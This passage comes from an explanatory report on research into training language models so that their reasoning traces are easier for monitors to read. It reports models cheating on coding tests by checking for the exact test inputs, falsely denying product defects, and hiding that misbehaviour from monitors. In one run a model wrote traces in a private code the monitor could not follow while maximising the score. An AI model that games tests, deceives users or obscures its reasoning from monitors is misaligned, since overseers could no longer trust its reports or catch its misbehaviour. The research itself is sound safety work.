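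The training also improved monitoring of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in which no monitoring problem had been induced. A monitor read part of a trace and predicted whether the response to a harmful request would be safe. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe responses, rose on three collections of requests: from 63.8% to 74.6% on HarmBench, from 68.1% to 73.4% on StrongREJECT and from 64.5% to 69.8% on SORRY-Bench. The training also made the traces shorter. Rewarding length instead lowered balanced accuracy on all three collections.

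Results for consequential spans, which are passages that change the probability of the final answer, were mixed. With the looser limit of ε = 1, the share of GPQA traces with at least one such span rose from 37.4% to 41.9% for the model with shortened traces, and span density rose from 26.4% to 30.7%. For the original model, the share rose from 41.9% to 45.5%, but density fell slightly. On moral disputes, a smaller model's traces roughly doubled in length. The share rose from 15% to 18%, but density fell from 7.3% to 4.3%. The 95% intervals for the share overlap widely in every comparison, so the evidence that more traces contain consequential reasoning is weak.

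### More revealing traces or different behavior

A monitor can catch a larger share of misbehavior because the traces now reveal misbehavior they used to hide, which Anwar and colleagues call revelation. The share can also rise because the model stops misbehaving in the cases where it used to hide its misbehavior, a change in both trace and behavior that they call replacement.

To see what had changed in the coding model, they swapped traces between the versions from before and after training. The starting model wrote a correct program 12.0% of the time with its own traces and 47.6% with the trained model's. The trained model succeeded 48.2% of the time with its own traces and 10.8% with the starting model's. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from writing different traces rather than from a change in how the model turns a trace into a program. This is strong evidence of replacement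 and also shows that the programs depend on the traces.

Replacement can't explain everything on coding, though. Before training, the monitor caught cheating in 9 of 768 programs (1.2%). Afterward, it caught cheating in 369 of 3,840 (9.6%). Removing hidden cheating would not, by itself, have raised this share eightfold.

Matched comparisons also suggest that the trained model revealed more of its cheating. On problems where the model cheated both before and after training, the share of cheating the monitor caught rose from less than 2% to 37.8%. The starting model nearly always cheated by checking for the exact inputs used in the visible tests. Among programs that did this, the share caught rose from 1.4% to 42.4%.

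Both effects reduced undetected cheating, which fell from about 85% of all programs to 17%. The drop in cheating alone would have reduced it to 26%, and the improvement in detection alone would have reduced it to 54%, so the change in behavior had the larger effect.

The customer-support result is weaker evidence of revelation than the jump from 39.5% to 93.1% suggests. When the product had a defect, the monitor caught a false denial in about 22% of cases before training and 23% after, while the denials it missed fell from about 34% of cases to 2%. Training could have produced this pattern by turning hidden denials into honest answers and leaving the open ones alone. The share of denials caught still rose from 38.6% to 92.6% when the researchers looked only at scenarios with a denial both before and after training. However, they sampled four replies per scenario, so hidden denials could have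 disappeared within these scenarios too.

On SORRY-Bench, the rate of unsafe responses hardly changed, from 21.9% before training to 22.8% after, so a drop in misbehavior can't explain why the monitor improved there.

Anwar and colleagues also asked a language model whether each program followed the plan in its trace. On coding, agreement rose from 6.8% to 78.6%. In this sample, the monitor caught 65 of the 88 cheating programs that matched their traces, but only 6 of the 56 that didn't. Cutting traces short also had a larger effect on the outcome after training, in both coding and customer support, which suggests that the model depended more on its traces.

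On harmful requests, monitoring improved after training even though cutting the traces short had no greater effect than before. One reason is that the traces became less misleading. Among partial traces that preceded a safe response on HarmBench, the share that stated a plan to comply with the harmful request fell from 68.8% before training to 23.6% after.

### When the score becomes the target

The score uses the model's own probabilities, so training on it can reward the model for writing in a private code. Anwar and colleagues saw signs of this in their information-theoretic paper, when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to solve simple equations in a setting where misleading the monitor also earned reward. Five runs included the information score. In one, the model gave up on misleading the monitor, and in three it partly succeeded at both goals. In the fifth, it did badly on the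 equations and wrote traces that the monitor couldn't follow. That run had by far the highest information score, so a developer who looked only at the score would have picked the worst run.

The limit on D in *Monitorability Is Trainable* discourages private codes but doesn't rule them out, since the model can still write new kinds of traces. Anwar and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, calculating the score with a different model's probabilities, so that a code the second model can't decode wouldn't raise the score.

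The limit also protects performance. When the model was trained without it, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating on coding, but false alarms rose to 20.1% and only 20.7% of programs passed every test. G-mean² would still rank this model above the one trained with the limit, at 0.44 compared with 0.36, because it gives missed cheats and false alarms equal weight and doesn't measure whether the programs work. On GPQA, removing the limit cut accuracy from 46.6% to 27.4%, nearly quadrupled the average trace length to 1,931 tokens and lowered the monitorability rating.

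A developer who trains on the score should therefore judge the result with measures that the training didn't use. Good measures are task performance, the rate of misbehavior, and detection and false-alarm rates on labeled cases, preferably with monitors from several model families.

### How far the evidence reaches

Most of the models in these experiments had between 3 and 12 billion parameters. The largest, GPT-OSS-120B, is much less capable than current frontier models, which can also do more without a reasoning trace. There were also few runs. The 37.4% detection rate on coding comes from five runs and has a standard error of 7.2 points. The customer-support results come from two runs, and the 24.5% rate of false denials has a standard error of 11.2 points.

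Usman Anwar and Tim Bakker are joint first authors of both papers, which share an estimator and a coding environment. The second paper extends the first but isn't an independent replication. Some evidence suggests that the results don't depend on one model or judge. In the first paper, the researchers repeated the Lean experiment with Google's Gemma-4-12B and found the same pattern. In the second, judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all rated the repaired GPQA traces as more monitorable, by similar amounts.

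Neither paper shows whether the gains would last through further training, or whether they would hold if the model adapted to evade the monitor after its traces were repaired. The closest test measured how often GPT-OSS-120B followed instructions that restricted what it wrote in its trace. After adjusting for trace length, the version with shortened traces complied 6.1% of the time before training on the score, and 6.0% or 7.0% of the time after it, depending on ε. The training therefore doesn't seem to make the model much better at controlling its traces when prompted to. A harder test would use a model that had learned to hide something because it was rewarded for doing so.
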